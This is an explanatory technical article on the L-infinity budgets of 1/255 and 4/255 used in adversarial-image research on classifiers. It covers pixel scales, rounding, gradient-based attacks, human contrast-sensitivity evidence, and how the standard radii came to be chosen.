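# L-infinity perturbation budgets of 1/255 and 4/255: what they permit and whether people can see the changes

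## What a budget of 1/255 or 4/255 permits

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that a computer model gives a wrong answer, or an answer the attacker chose. The usual target is an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. The alteration can be so small that a photograph still looks ordinary to a person, yet the classifier labels it as an entirely different object. Researchers have spent more than a decade finding such alterations and training models to resist them.

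To compare attacks or defences, researchers need a rule for how much an attacker may change an image. The most widely studied rule caps how far each colour value of each pixel may move, and 1/255 and 4/255 are among its most common settings. Papers often call changes of this size imperceptible, which is a claim about what people can see, but the cap only limits how much the numbers change.

### Levels and the largest change

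Each pixel in a digital photograph usually holds three values, one each for red, green and blue. In an 8-bit image these are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is called a level. A budget of 1/255 is one level, written as a fraction of the full range, and 4/255 is four levels.

The set of changes that an attacker adds to the colour values is a perturbation. To give it a single size, most of this research uses the L-infinity norm, which is the largest single change, whatever the other changes are:

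‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

Here δ₁ to δₙ are the changes to the n colour values. The budget, ε, is the largest norm the experiment allows. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes it as a "maximum budget" for each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change.

The scale also has ends. A value of 254 cannot rise by four levels, because the file format stops at 255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the whole rule as one clipping formula:

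new value = min(255, X + ε, max(0, X − ε, X′))

X is the original value and X′ is the attack's candidate value. When ε is 4/255, an original value of 100 can end up anywhere from 96 to 104, but a value of 2 can only end up between 0 and 6, and a value of 255 between 251 and 255. An attacker therefore has about half the usual range in pure white and pure black areas.

### The same budget on other scales

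For most classifiers, code first converts pixel values from the 0 to 255 scale to a more convenient range, and there is no standard one. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) found three conventions among well-known models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, alone. If i is the stored value, the classifier Inception-v3 takes i/255 − 0.5 in one software package and 2i/255 − 1 in another, while the code for the VGG and ResNet families of classifiers subtracts an average without rescaling the values. Converting a budget means multiplying the fraction by the length of the new scale.

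| Budget | Scale 0 to 255 | Scale 0 to 1 | Scale −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 |
| 4/255 | 4 | 0.0157 | 0.0314 |

Confusing pixel scales is easy, and it can change the budget substantially. Entering 4/255 into a program whose images run from −1 to 1 sets a budget of two levels, half of what was intended. Entering 4 into a program that works from 0 to 1 sets no limit, because the whole range is only 1 wide. Readers need to check the scale even in careful papers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a budget of .007 for its best-known picture. That would be nearly two levels on a scale from 0 to 1, but the paper explains that it matches the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the model's own conversion, so it is one level. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) calls ε = 8 a common choice and means eight levels,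 while Carlini and Wagner report every distance on the 0 to 1 scale.

*RoBIC* (2021), which proposes a robustness benchmark, goes further and calls it a mistake to measure distortion on the converted numbers, because a real attacker supplies an image and does not directly alter the model's internal copy of it. That seems right for judging what a person might see, since a screen displays pixel levels rather than the converted numbers.

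### A 224 by 224 photograph, worked through

Many classifiers take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. That is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values.

If none of an image's 150,528 values is near an end of the scale, each has three options in whole levels at 1/255 (down one, unchanged or up one) and nine at 4/255. The choices are independent, so the options multiply; *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) uses the same reasoning to count the ways of rounding a perturbation. This gives 3^150,528 images within the smaller budget, or about 10^71,820, and 9^150,528 within the larger, or about 10^143,640. Clipping at the ends of the scale lowers these counts, but even an all-black image, whose values can only rise, has more than 10^105,000 neighbours at 4/255.

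The budget also limits the overall change as measured by two other common metrics. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all 150,528 values move by the full budget, the L2 norm is the budget times the square root of 150,528, or about 388 times the budget. On the 0 to 1 scale, that is 1.52 at 1/255 and 6.09 at 4/255. The peak signal-to-noise ratio compares the full range of 255 with the root-mean-square change, in decibels, so a higher figure means a smaller change. It is about 48.1 dB when every value moves by one level and 36.1 dB when every value moves by four.

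Unlike the L2 norm, the L-infinity norm of a perturbation does not grow with the size of the image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers, uses 4/255 for ImageNet models of every input resolution because the limit applies to each colour value separately. On a 299 by 299 image, this budget allows an L2 norm of up to 8.12.

### What the budget leaves open

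An attacker who raises just one of an image's 150,528 colour values by four levels makes a change with an L-infinity norm of 4/255, and so does an attacker who changes all of them by four levels. The second change has an L2 norm 388 times that of the first, and the signal-to-noise ratio of the one-value change is about 88 dB. Within the budget, the attacker can choose how many values to change, whether to raise or lower each one, and how to arrange the increases and decreases across the picture.

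Perturbations of the same size can have different effects, depending on which colour values go up and which go down. For example, a photograph with no values near the ends of the scale can be changed in three ways. Raising every value by four levels makes the picture slightly lighter. Raising or lowering each value by four levels at random adds a fine grain. In the third version, each value also moves by four levels, but the directions are calculated from a particular classifier and chosen to push its answer away from the truth. All three changes have an L-infinity norm of 4/255, an L2 norm of 6.09 and a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 36.1 dB, so these measures don't distinguish the attack from the slight lightening.

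Kurakin and colleagues note that models misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger. This happens because the many small calculated changes in an adversarial image add up inside the model, while random changes mostly cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits and then attacked them with a budget of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale (about 64 levels, far above the budgets at issue here). A classifier with ordinary training got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong. As a control, they trained another on digits with random changes of plus or minus the full budget, and it still got 86.2% wrong. Training on calculated perturbations of the same maximum size cut the error to 17.9%. Evidently, a model learns very little about the worst image within a budget from random samples of it.

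"Random noise at 4/255" is ambiguous. Coin-toss noise uses the full budget everywhere. The random attack in *Defensive Quantization*, which the paper treats as the weakest attack, instead draws each change evenly from the range −ε to +ε. In whole levels at 4/255, that gives an L2 norm of about 3.9 and a ratio of 39.9 dB. This noise and an attack that pushes most values to the limit are equally strong only in the L-infinity sense.

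### Rounding to whole levels

Attack programs mostly compute with fractional colour values, but ordinary image files store whole levels. Carlini and Wagner, for example, treat colour values as continuous while they search, then round each one to the nearest level. Rounding removes any change smaller than half a level and turns a change of 0.6 of a level into a full level.

Rounding to the nearest level cannot push a perturbation over a budget of 1/255 or 4/255, because the original values and the budget are both whole numbers of levels. Within the budget, it can still shift each value by up to half a level, which is half of the smaller budget and an eighth of the larger one. *DMS* (2024) also lists two rougher methods, rounding up and truncation (dropping the decimals). Truncation always rounds down, so a value lowered from 100 to 99.9 becomes 99, while a value raised from 100 to 100.9 returns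 to 100.

Rounding to whole levels weakens some attacks more than others. Bu and colleagues ran 20 published tools and found that 14 had fewer successes after rounding, including eight that lost more than half. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack fell from 100% to 10%, and DeepFool's fell from 100% to 23%. The 10% somewhat understates what Carlini and Wagner's method can do, because they had also proposed a repair step that adjusts values one at a time after rounding. Bu and colleagues tested that step separately, on handwritten digits, and found that it raised the success rate considerably.

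Rounding hurts attacks that look for the smallest change that works. They stop just across the border between two categories, as *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains, and rounding can move the image back across it. The same paper found that rounding made almost no difference with larger distortions. In tests by Bu and colleagues, Kurakin and colleagues' iterative attack, which moves in steps of exactly one level, lost none of its successes. A version from another toolkit, which afterwards searches for the smallest successful change, lost 90% of its successes in their tests.

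A success rate measured at 1/255 on unrounded pixel values may be for images that no PNG file can store. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) avoids this problem because its results come only from valid images mapped back to the 0 to 255 range. Rounding is much less of a problem for an attack that changes most values by the full four levels.

### Searching within the budget

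Nobody can try 10^143,640 images one by one. The standard method of search is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack models and to train resistant ones. It works like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Calculate, for every colour value at once, whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. These slopes are the gradient.
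3. Move every value a small, fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Return any value that has gone too far to the edge of its permitted range. This is the projection, and for the L-infinity norm it is just the clipping formula above.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising, then perhaps begin again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

As a simplified example, a colour value starts unchanged at 100, with a budget of four levels and steps of one level. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value moves to 101, 102, 103 and 104, then stays at 104 because it has reached the limit. If changes elsewhere in the picture alter the model's response and reverse the gradient along the way, the value moves back down. The older fast gradient sign method moves every value by the full budget in a single step, using only the gradient at the original image.

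An attack can fail to find an adversarial image that exists within the budget, so robust accuracy measured with an attack, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly, is an upper bound on the true figure. Croce and colleagues point out that a weak attack makes a model look more resistant than it is, and that computing the exact figure is in general intractable. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. Gradient searches therefore probably miss little that other gradient searches would find, though isolated worse cases could still exist.

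Step 2 needs the model's weights. An attack computed with that access is called a white-box attack, and robustness tests usually assume it because it represents the worst case. In a black-box attack, as defined by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it queries. One black-box method is transfer, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on a model they have and tries it on the one they don't. This often works, but less reliably than a white-box attack. The most resistant model that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box and transferred attacks.

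Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, that may mean confusing one breed of sled dog with another. A targeted attack must produce a specific answer chosen in advance, so it follows the gradient toward that answer rather than just away from the right one. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the category to which the model assigned the lowest probability, to get mistakes such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane.

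Carlini and Wagner report that they could give an ImageNet photograph any label they wanted by flipping only the lowest bit of its colour values, which moves an even value up one level and an odd value down one. A budget of 1/255 allows more freedom, since each value can move in either direction. However, the averages they report suggest that one level was not enough for every image and target. Across their 1,000 test images, the mean L-infinity distance was 0.004 (about one level) for untargeted attacks, 0.006 (about one and a half levels) for a randomly chosen target, and 0.01 (about two and a half levels) for the hardest targets.

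A budget like 4/255 only partly describes an attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends in its checklist that researchers also state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and justify the norm limit they chose.

### Invisible, unnoticed, or still the same label

Papers usually justify the budget by appealing to human vision, but they tend to conflate three claims. The strictest is that viewers cannot see the change, meaning that when shown the original and the altered picture under stated conditions, they tell them apart no better than chance. A weaker claim is that viewers would not notice the change if they saw only the altered picture and had no reason to look for anything. The third is that the correct label stays the same, so a picture of a dog is still plainly a picture of a dog.

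Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, draw similar distinctions from the attacker's point of view. They separate perturbed inputs that nobody can distinguish from the original, inputs that merely look unsuspicious, and perturbed inputs that preserve the original's content. Their example of the last is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The audience will tolerate visible cropping as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would strictly need an indistinguishable change and found no compelling example.

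If viewers cannot tell two pictures apart, they will not notice the change in ordinary use and have no grounds for labelling the pictures differently. But a change that goes unnoticed in ordinary use, or that leaves the label the same, may still be visible. People can see grain all over a photograph and still name the dog in it without hesitation, and they can miss a change at a glance but find it when asked to compare. Gilmer and colleagues point out that detection depends on how long observers have and whether they are motivated to find a difference, so a claim that a change is imperceptible is incomplete unless it specifies the viewing conditions.

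Writers can shift within a page between saying that a perturbation preserves an image's true label and saying that people cannot see it. Croce and colleagues say that the budgets in *RobustBench* come from earlier work and are small enough that the true label should not change. Soon after, they contrast visible corruptions such as blur with adversarial perturbations, which they take to be imperceptible. NIST writes that attackers often design adversarial images to be imperceptible, and then explains that the change is small enough for a person still to recognise the image correctly. Mądry and colleagues say only that the permitted set should capture "perceptual similarity", which could mean almost any of these things.

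Each claim needs a different test. To find out whether people can see a change, an experimenter has to show them altered and original pictures together, with some identical pairs mixed in to detect guessing. To find out whether people would notice the change unprompted, the experimenter needs viewers who haven't been told that anything was altered. Asking viewers to name the object in an altered photograph tests whether they can identify it, and they could all answer correctly even if they all saw the noise.

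## How large these changes are on a screen

The light a screen gives off is not proportional to the pixel value stored in the image file. A pixel stored as 128, about half the maximum of 255, gives off about 22% as much light as one stored as 255. A four-level change can therefore be a large or small change in light, depending on the starting value.

### From levels to light

Most images on the web follow a standard called sRGB, which sets how much light each stored value should produce. Dividing the stored value by 255 gives V, and then:

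light = V / 12.92, if V is 0.04045 or less

light = ((V + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, if V is higher

The result is a fraction of the screen's full output. For a grey pixel, whose red, green and blue values are equal, it is also the pixel's luminance relative to white. Luminance is the amount of light weighted by the eye's sensitivity to different wavelengths. For mid-grey (128), the formula gives 0.2159. Raising the pixel value by one level gives 0.2195, an increase of 1.7%, and raising it by four levels gives 0.2307, an increase of 6.9%.

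| Starting grey | Luminance (white = 100%) | One level up | Four levels up | Four levels up, 1% glare | Four levels up, 5% glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (dark) | 0.7% | +7.2% | +31% | +13% | +3.8% |
| 128 (middle) | 21.6% | +1.7% | +6.9% | +6.6% | +5.6% |
| 230 (light) | 79.1% | +1.0% | +4.0% | +3.9% | +3.7% |

The increase for dark grey is as large as 31% because dark grey emits very little light. On the reference screen in the sRGB standard, white has a luminance of 80 candelas per square metre (cd/m²). The dark grey has a luminance of 0.56 cd/m², and four more levels add 0.17, whereas at mid-grey four levels add 1.19. Room light also reflects off the screen, and this glare adds the same amount to every pixel. The standard sets this glare at 1% of white for a dim room and 5% for a typical one. In the dim room, the glare is 0.8 cd/m², more than the dark grey emits, and it reduces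 the four-level increase from 31% to 13%. In a typical room, the increase is under 4%.

These figures assume that all three colour values rise or fall together, which gives the largest change in luminance. Green supplies about 72% of white's luminance, red 21% and blue 7%. Raising only the blue value of a mid-grey pixel by four levels increases its luminance by 0.5%, compared with 4.9% for green. An attack raises or lowers each colour value separately, so in many pixels the changes in luminance partly cancel and leave a slight tint.

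### The faintest pattern people can see

People are much better at seeing differences between neighbouring areas than at judging absolute amounts of light. Vision scientists therefore describe a pattern by its contrast:

contrast = (highest luminance − lowest luminance) / (highest luminance + lowest luminance)

A pattern that swings one level either side of mid-grey, from 127 to 129, has a contrast of about 1.7%. One that swings four levels, from 124 to 132, has a contrast of about 6.75%. To know if either pattern is visible, we need the contrast threshold, which is the contrast at which viewers detect a pattern at an agreed success rate.

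Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, measured how much contrast people needed to see small striped patches that faded out at the edges. Each patch appeared in one quarter of a plain screen, and viewers had to say which quarter, with no time limit and free eye movement. The lowest contrast they reliably detected was 2% to 3%.

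That best case depends on the stripes' spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of the viewer's field of vision. One degree covers about a centimetre on a screen 60 cm away. Viewers did best at one to two cycles per degree, which at that distance means stripes a few millimetres wide. They needed more contrast to see broader or finer stripes.

Visibility also depends on brightness. In the curves Wuerger and colleagues fitted to their data, the lowest threshold for light-dark stripes is about 13% on a very dim background of 0.02 cd/m². It falls to 2.7% at 2 cd/m² and 2.0% at 200 cd/m², then rises to 3.9% in very bright light at 7,000 cd/m². Mid-grey on the 80 cd/m² reference screen is about 17 cd/m², which is close to ideal for seeing faint patterns.

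For fine patterns, distance matters a great deal. Ahumada and Watson, in *A spatial standard observer based on contrast energy*, give a simple rule for spatial frequencies (f) above five cycles per degree:

loss of sensitivity, in decibels = 1.175 f − 4.45

Each 20-decibel loss in sensitivity raises the contrast threshold tenfold. On a monitor with pixels 0.25 mm wide, viewed from 60 cm, one degree covers about 42 pixels, so stripes one pixel wide have a frequency of 21 cycles per degree. The loss there is about 20 decibels, so viewers need ten times as much contrast as in the best case. From 86 cm, the same stripes reach 30 cycles per degree, and viewers need about 35 times as much contrast as in the best case. Enlarging the picture fourfold at 60 cm lowers the frequency to about five cycles per degree, where the loss is less than 2 decibels.

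### One level and four levels on plain grey

For one-pixel stripes viewed from 60 cm, multiplying the best small-patch threshold of 2% by ten gives a threshold of about 20%. Both the one-level stripes (1.7% contrast) and the four-level stripes (6.75%) are well below that. Other measurements start lower. In *A New Perceptual Bias Reveals Suboptimal Population Decoding of Sensory Responses*, viewers needed a contrast of only 0.8% to detect stripes at 5.5 cycles per degree, which Ahumada and Watson's rule scales to about 6.5% for one-pixel stripes. At that threshold, one-level stripes would still be far too faint to see, but four-level stripes would be right at the limit of visibility.

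Random pixel noise is easier to see than regular one-pixel stripes because neighbouring pixels sometimes shift the same way by chance, forming larger patches. If each pixel moves up or down four levels at random, the changes within a block of four by four pixels mostly cancel, but the block's average still typically differs from grey by about one level, or 1.7%. Blocks of that size correspond to roughly five cycles per degree, where the measured threshold for stripes was 0.8%. The comparison is rough because the patches are irregular, but it suggests that an attentive viewer could see four-level noise on a blank grey screen at 60 cm. With one-level noise, the blocks differ by only 0.4%, which is probably too little to see.

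If the same changes form a slow ripple, with one cycle every 20 to 40 pixels, the pattern has one to two cycles per degree, where people see best. The four-level ripple has two to three times the contrast that Wuerger and colleagues' viewers needed, so it should be easy to see. The one-level ripple, at 1.7% contrast, is just below their threshold for a small patch, but a ripple across a whole image is easier to detect. Their measurements at two to six cycles per degree imply that a tenfold larger area lowers the threshold by a factor of two to three, which would make even the one-level ripple visible on plain grey.

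Visibility also depends on colour. Wuerger and colleagues found that viewers were several times more sensitive to broad red-green patterns than to light-dark ones when contrast was measured as a change in the response of the eye's colour receptors. *The perception of static colored noise* (2008) reports the reverse for noise on a plain background, where viewers detected noise in lightness at a lower strength than noise in hue or in chroma, the vividness of a colour. The two results use different patterns and units, so they don't necessarily conflict. A gradual change in tint across an image may still be more visible than its change in luminance suggests.

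Raising every pixel value by four levels is the limiting case of a slow ripple, in which the change is the same across the whole image. This adds no pattern, so someone who sees only the altered picture has nothing to compare it with.

### Bands in smooth gradients

People see one-level steps quite often in ordinary life. An 8-bit image has to show a slow fade, such as a clear sky or a soft shadow, in discrete steps. For example, a fade from 120 to 136 over 1,600 pixels has strips about 100 pixels wide, each one level lighter than the last. Viewers may see the edges between these strips as bands. HDR-VDP's *About the data set*, which documents test patterns for a program that predicts visible differences between images, warns of visible banding in its own illustrations and attributes it to 8-bit files and the display panel.

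Wuerger and colleagues faced the same problem. Their display hardware took 8-bit signals, so they used dithering and a related technique to get the equivalent of 10 bits and prevent banding. Even without banding, steps of a full level would have been too coarse to measure the thresholds, which were hardly larger than a swing of one level at mid-grey.

Dithering scatters one-level changes over individual pixels, so the average brightness rises smoothly even though each pixel still holds a whole-number level. This noise hides the one-level edges that would otherwise appear as bands. The edges and the noise both have an L-infinity norm of 1/255, but people see a long straight edge far more easily than scattered dots. Banding is therefore good evidence that people can see a one-level change in a favourable arrangement, but it is little help in judging whether they can see an attack whose changes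 alternate from pixel to pixel.

### How texture hides noise

All the thresholds so far are for plain backgrounds. Detail in the background makes an added pattern harder to see, an effect called masking. In the experiment that produced the 0.8% threshold above, placing the same stripes in broadband noise, a random texture with detail of every size, raised the threshold to 10.3%. A four-level ripple at 5.5 cycles per degree has about eight times the contrast viewers need on plain grey, but it falls below the threshold in that noise.

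To hide the pattern, the texture has to contain detail of about the same size. When the researchers used noise with everything between roughly 1.4 and 22 cycles per degree removed, the threshold was only 1.3%. So grass or gravel can hide fine grain very well, but the gradual shading of a cloud hardly helps.

In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) attacked models that answer questions about pictures. They too observed that perturbations were easier to see in flat regions than in highly textured ones. Their main attack had no budget, and the smallest budget they tried was 20/255, so the changes were much larger than those at issue here. Still, the unlimited attack scored better on computed image quality than a version capped at 51/255. They attribute this to texture, because a change's visibility depends so much on where it falls.

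Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, designed an attack that uses masking and tested it on people. They modified the iterative attack of Kurakin and colleagues, which changes the whole picture, to change only pixels with high local entropy, a measure of how varied the nearby grey values are. This confined the changes to edges and busy textures and left smooth areas untouched.

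The experiment used 80 ImageNet photographs and two adversarial versions of each, one made with the ordinary attack and one with the hidden attack. Both versions had to make the classifier Inception-v3 assign the same wrong label with 99% confidence. The 35 participants judged 240 pairs in random order. Each original appeared once beside a copy of itself, once beside the ordinary attack and once beside the hidden one. Each pair stayed on screen for five seconds, and participants had no time limit for clicking "Identical" or "Different".

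Participants almost always recognised identical pairs as identical. They called the ordinary attack identical to the original less than half the time, and the hidden attack more than half the time. The difference between the two attacks was very large (an effect size of 2.29 standard deviations). Participants still called the hidden attacks identical significantly less often than pairs that really were identical, so they must have spotted some of the changes. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that viewers did not perceive the hidden attacks as different from the originals, which goes further than their statistics support.

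These perturbations were probably far larger than 4/255. Göpfert and colleagues set the cap at 1.0, the full range from black to white, so it placed no practical limit on the attack. The attack moved values by about one level per step, for up to 1,000 steps, and stopped when the classifier was confident enough. The paper does not report how far the final values were from the originals. Three demonstration images, in which the attack covered only part of the picture, took 14, 17 and 86 steps, so single values there could have moved by up to about that many levels. The study shows that placement affects how visible an attack is, but not whether people can see a four-level one. Restricting an attack to fewer pixels generally means changing those pixels more, so the less visible version may well have had the larger L-infinity norm.

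### From striped patches to photographs

Threshold data are most useful for identifying changes that people are unlikely to notice. If attentive viewers can't find a pattern on a plain grey screen at a good brightness, someone glancing at a photograph is very unlikely to notice it. This probably applies to one-level pixel noise at a normal viewing distance. Four-level noise is harder to judge, and whether people see it could depend on whether they lean in or enlarge the picture.

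However, a pattern below the threshold isn't necessarily imperceptible. Wuerger and colleagues set their threshold at 81% correct answers in a task where guessing gives 25%, so people would still have done better than chance with somewhat fainter patterns. Thresholds also vary between people and conditions. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024), in *castleCSF*, note that sensitivity declines with age and is higher with two eyes than with one. The single model they fitted to data from 18 studies had an error of 3.59 decibels, or a factor of about 1.5, which is enough to move a four-level pattern from one side of the threshold to the other.

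A change that exceeds the threshold on plain grey may still be invisible in a photograph. Ashraf and colleagues point out that contrast sensitivity describes only a limited class of artificial patterns, and that predicting visible differences on complex backgrounds also requires a model of masking. An adversarial perturbation mixes many spatial frequencies and colours, and the photograph under it masks some parts more than others. Looking at natural scenes also makes people less sensitive to coarse patterns than looking at a blank field does.

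HDR-VDP gets closer to real pictures by including thresholds for noise and stripes added to photographs, with separate tests for areas such as sky and rock. But each distortion covered only a small region, and viewers saw four images side by side, so they knew there was something to find. An attack usually covers the whole photograph, so a careful viewer has many chances to find a smooth patch where the noise shows. Casual viewers have no reason to search, and if they notice faint grain in a sky, they may assume the camera caused it.

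## How the radii were chosen, from the 2014 panda image to the ImageNet benchmark

Researchers chose the usual budgets without first measuring what people can see. Those who gave a reason based their choice on the precision of an image file, the look of some sample pictures, or the practice of earlier papers. Many researchers call the budget a radius because the permitted images extend the same distance from the original on every side.

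### The panda and the precision argument

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to a photograph could make a classifier mislabel it. Their search was slow and looked for the smallest change that worked, so the size of the change varied from picture to picture. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the size in advance and looked for the most harmful change of that size. In their demonstration, they moved each colour value in a photograph of a giant panda by one level, and GoogLeNet, a classifier built at Google, labelled the result a gibbon. They described the change as imperceptibly small in the caption but did not test this with viewers.

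Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore such changes because of the limited precision of images. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white. If an attacker changes every colour value by less than that, the file can't record the difference, so a rational classifier has no reason to change its answer. They wrote that, for well-separated categories, the answer should stay the same as long as ‖δ‖∞ < ε, where ε is small enough for the camera or the file format to discard.

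The panda doesn't meet that condition, because its pixels change by one level, which is the smallest change that an 8-bit file keeps. Strictly, the argument applies to changes smaller than one level, which a classifier reading an ordinary image file would never receive.

Sensor noise extends the precision argument a little. It shifts many of the values between two photographs of the same still scene, so a one-level difference in a single value reveals little about the scene. But an attacker can change 150,528 values, and the pattern they form can carry information even when no single value does. A gradual one-level ripple may be visible on a plain grey screen, and in a photograph it could be the faint shading of a cloud, which a classifier might reasonably use. So precision alone can't show that models should ignore every one-level change, and it provides even less support for a four-level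 budget.

The .007 in the panda's caption is this one level on GoogLeNet's input scale. The caption doesn't give the scale's range, but if the inputs run from −1 to 1, one level is 2/255, or about .0078, which truncates to .007.

### Why many small changes add up

The other argument in the same paper has lasted better. It explains how one-level changes can matter to a classifier at all.

A linear unit, the simplest part of a neural network, multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the original image, w the weights and δ the perturbation, the unit's response to the altered image is:

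w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

The attacker controls only the last term, which is the sum of every change times its weight. Since the cap applies to each change separately, the attacker can maximise each product separately, by raising a value by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative. Each product then adds ε times the size of its weight. With n values and an average weight size of m, the whole response shifts by:

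shift = ε × m × n

For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, n, the number of pixel values, is 150,528. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and pixel values run from 0 to 1. At 1/255, the attacker can shift the response by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. At 4/255, the shift is about 23.6. If each value instead moves up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the products cancel, and the typical shift is only about 0.015. The attacker's shift at 1/255 is about 388 times as large as this random shift, and that ratio is the square root of n.

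The figure of 5.9 is large compared with the unit's response to an actual picture. If positive and negative weights occur at random in equal numbers, a plain mid-grey image typically produces a response of about 1.9 in either direction. An attack that moves no value by more than one level can therefore change the response by about three times as much as the picture itself produces. This ratio depends on the number of inputs, not on the choice of 0.01, because larger weights would increase both figures by the same factor. Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. The unit responds most to whatever lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the image are far stronger.

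However, this calculation is for a unit connected to the whole picture. In many image classifiers, the first units are each connected to only a small patch, for example 7 by 7 pixels, which is 147 colour values. A one-level attack shifts the output of such a unit by about a tenth of the typical response to mid-grey. The formula applies to a whole classifier only if the whole calculation from pixels to answer behaves roughly like one large linear unit.

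Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are vulnerable to small perturbations because they behave too much like linear models. Before their paper, the usual guess was that extreme nonlinearity made networks vulnerable. They pointed out that engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. When the parts are more strongly curved, engineers carefully tune the network to keep them mostly in their responsive, nearly linear range.

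### The fast gradient sign method

If a classifier really is close to linear, an attacker doesn't need a long search. The attacker can treat the classifier as linear around the photograph in question and apply the same rule as above, with the gradient in place of the weights:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, which depends on the classifier's weights θ, the image x and the correct label y, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope in the gradient is positive or negative. An L-infinity cap limits each pixel value separately, so a value with a very gentle slope moves as far as one with a steep slope. The attack takes one backward pass through the network, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make the panda image.

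For logistic regression, a linear classifier that chooses between two categories, the method gives the worst perturbation exactly. They trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on unaltered digits to 99% with ε at .25 on the 0 to 1 scale. The method is only an approximation on deep networks, but it still worked well. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, got 87.15% of attacked images wrong at an ε of .1 and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. That .1 doesn't convert neatly into levels, because their preprocessing had stretched the scale.

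Later experiments support the linear account for small budgets but show its limits at larger ones. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for the one-step method to nearly match a full search. At larger budgets, networks trained only on one-step attacks learned to recognise the narrow kind of perturbation those attacks produce, and had no resistance to multi-step attacks.

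Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, with budgets from 2 to 128 levels. The one-step method halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, and raising the budget as far as 32 levels made hardly any further difference. If the network had been linear over that whole distance, a change many times larger should have done far more damage. Attacks that recalculated the gradient after every one-level step did better than the one-step method at these sizes, as expected if the gradient changes along the way.

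### Sixteen levels, then eight

The panda's radius was the smallest that the file format allows. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a radius of .25, which is about 64 levels and visible to anyone, so they needed a different justification. They reasoned that each pixel in a digit image means roughly "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should cope with values that change by a quarter of the range. They added that people read the altered digits without difficulty. In 2014, then, they were already making two different claims, that the panda's perturbation was invisible and that the digits' perturbation left the correct label unchanged.

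Kurakin and colleagues chose their ImageNet radius by looking at the results. At 128 levels, the one-step attack made photographs unrecognisable even to people. They limited their remaining experiments to 16 levels or fewer because, in their judgement, viewers perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all, and the attacks still caused many errors. They report no viewer test to support their judgement about visibility. Their choice also depended on the number of errors, since changes that were hard to see but caused few errors would have been of no use to them.

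Mądry and colleagues set the CIFAR-10 radius at 8 levels in 2017 but gave no reason for that number. For the L-infinity cap itself, they cited the loose aim of perceptual similarity and recent work that had studied the cap as a natural notion. They left richer measures of similarity to future research. For handwritten digits they used 0.3, close to the value Goodfellow and colleagues had used.

They did identify an upper limit. An attacker who can move every value by more than half the range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey image, so no classifier could recover the label. They mentioned this because an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, so its attack must have been too weak to find the grey image. Half the range is about 127 levels, roughly sixteen times the CIFAR-10 radius and thirty-two times 4/255.

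The 8 spread partly because of how adversarial training works. Mądry and colleagues wrote the training goal as a contest between two sides:

choose θ to minimise the average, over training images, of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

L is the loss. The inner "max" represents the attacker, who looks for the worst perturbation within the radius, and the outer minimisation represents training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. The radius is part of the formula, so training always targets a particular radius. When the researchers attacked their models with smaller budgets than in training, accuracy stayed the same or improved, but the digit classifier's accuracy fell sharply soon after the attack exceeded its training radius. A researcher who trained at 6 levels and tested at 8 would therefore look worse than a rival who trained at 8, even if the method was just as good. The simplest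 way to make the comparison fair was to use the same radius as earlier work.

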